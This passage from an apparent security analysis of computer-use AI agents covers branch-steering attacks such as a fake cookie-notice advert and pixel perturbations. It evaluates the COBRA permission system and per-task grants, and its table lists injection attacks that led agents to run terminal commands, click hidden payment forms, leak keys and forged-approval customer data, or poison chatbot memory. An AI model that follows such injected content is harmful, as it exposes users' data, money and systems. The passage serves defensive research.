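| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
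| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's headline claim that large models retain up to 57% of their performance comes from the last column, which counts a task as completed if any of the five attempts succeeded. On a real desktop, a failed attempt may already have sent or deleted something, so the single-attempt results are a better guide.

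The paper also claims an improvement of up to 19% for small models, based on three attempts. Of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically, UI-TARS completed 51 in one attempt with the planner, fewer than the 60 it completed alone.

Prompt injection can no longer add actions, but an attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrate two attacks in a browser. In one, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Most plans include a step to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. In the other, small changes to an advertisement's pixels make the perception model return the wrong position for a click.

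They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's structure and asking a second model to confirm the result. The comparison stopped the false cookie notice in some kinds of advertisement but not in others. The second model had trouble telling false notices from real ones, and the pixel attack got past it even when it was strict enough to reject many harmless pages.

COBRA, the system from Zingrillo and colleagues, keeps the blind planner and adds something close to grants. For each branch, the planner specifies in advance which sites and tools the agent may use and which values it may send. Fixed programs check every web request and tool call, and the permissions for a branch end when the agent leaves that branch.

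In the developers' own test, branch steering and related attacks succeeded about 94% of the time against a conventional agent and 90% against one with only a separate planner. COBRA stopped all of them. But an attack counted as successful only if the agent broke a limit in force, so the test could not detect harm within those limits.

The separation still lowered Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate. With that model in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 OSWorld-MCP tasks within five attempts, compared with 51.0% for the same model working normally. Small models did better with a stronger planner. UI-TARS completed 23.5% of tasks alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 as its planner.

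COBRA would not protect the whole e-mail task, because it does not check messages that a native mail client sends over SMTP or files that an application writes directly to disk. A desktop broker could enforce each branch's limits as grants instead. The program would open the grant for the draft only in the branch where the reply window has appeared. If the perception model misread C14, the program would still put the wrong figure into the draft.

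### Sorting the known failures

The following table sorts reported attacks by what narrow, task-specific grants would probably have done. The last row reflects the two WASP attacks that COBRA's checks could not cover. The other rows are inferences, because nobody appears to have rerun those attacks against a desktop broker. Jones and colleagues reported the text editor and hidden payment form attacks, and Chen and colleagues reported the forged approval in the DTap tests. The other attacks are among the eleven in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

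| Attack | Kind of agent | Probable effect of grants |
|---|---|---|
| A web page leads the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Computer-use agent | Stop it, if the task needs no terminal |
| A forum post leads the agent to install a text editor and change system files | Browser agent | Stop it, if the grants do not cover installing applications |
| A visible button covers a hidden payment form | Browser agent | Stop it, if the broker identifies what will receive the click |
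| A web page leads the agent to put its own files on a public server | Coding agent | Stop it, if the task needs no public server |
| A message leads the agent to search for other e-mails and hide them in a link | Office assistant | Narrow it to the messages that the agent may read |
| A work ticket leads the agent to leak passwords and keys | Coding agent | Narrow it to secrets inside the project |
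| A permitted `ping` command leaks keys | Coding agent | Narrow it to files that the task needs |
| A forged e-mail thread persuades the agent that the user approved sending customer data | Tool-calling agent | Narrow it, if the grants name recipients |
| A document plants instructions in a chatbot's memory, which then leaks later conversations | Chatbot | Leave it untouched, because the leak happens inside the application |
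| A model's output contains codes that a terminal carries out | Command-line tool | Leave it untouched |
| The agent posts harmful wording in a permitted comment | Browser agent | Leave it untouched |

The four attacks that grants would probably stop all use a power that the user's task did not require. The attacks that grants would only narrow mostly misuse data that the agent had some reason to read. The summary table in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* fits this pattern. It marks an information-flow failure in all eleven attacks but a least-privilege failure in only six, and the text adds a seventh. The attacks were chosen to illustrate the paper's principles, so these counts do not show how common each kind of failure is.

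Research has concentrated on only some of these problems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on agents in general and found that most defences address injection. No single kind of defence did well on all of robustness, coverage, cost and scalability, and stronger protection consistently took more time and computation.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* also distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where someone made it possible. In the attack with the hidden payment form, the user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The agent clicked the only button it could see, which submitted the payment because the browser was signed in to the payment site. A grant for the blog's button would address the click. Running the task in a browser without that login would have made the click harmless, even if the broker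 had misidentified the button.
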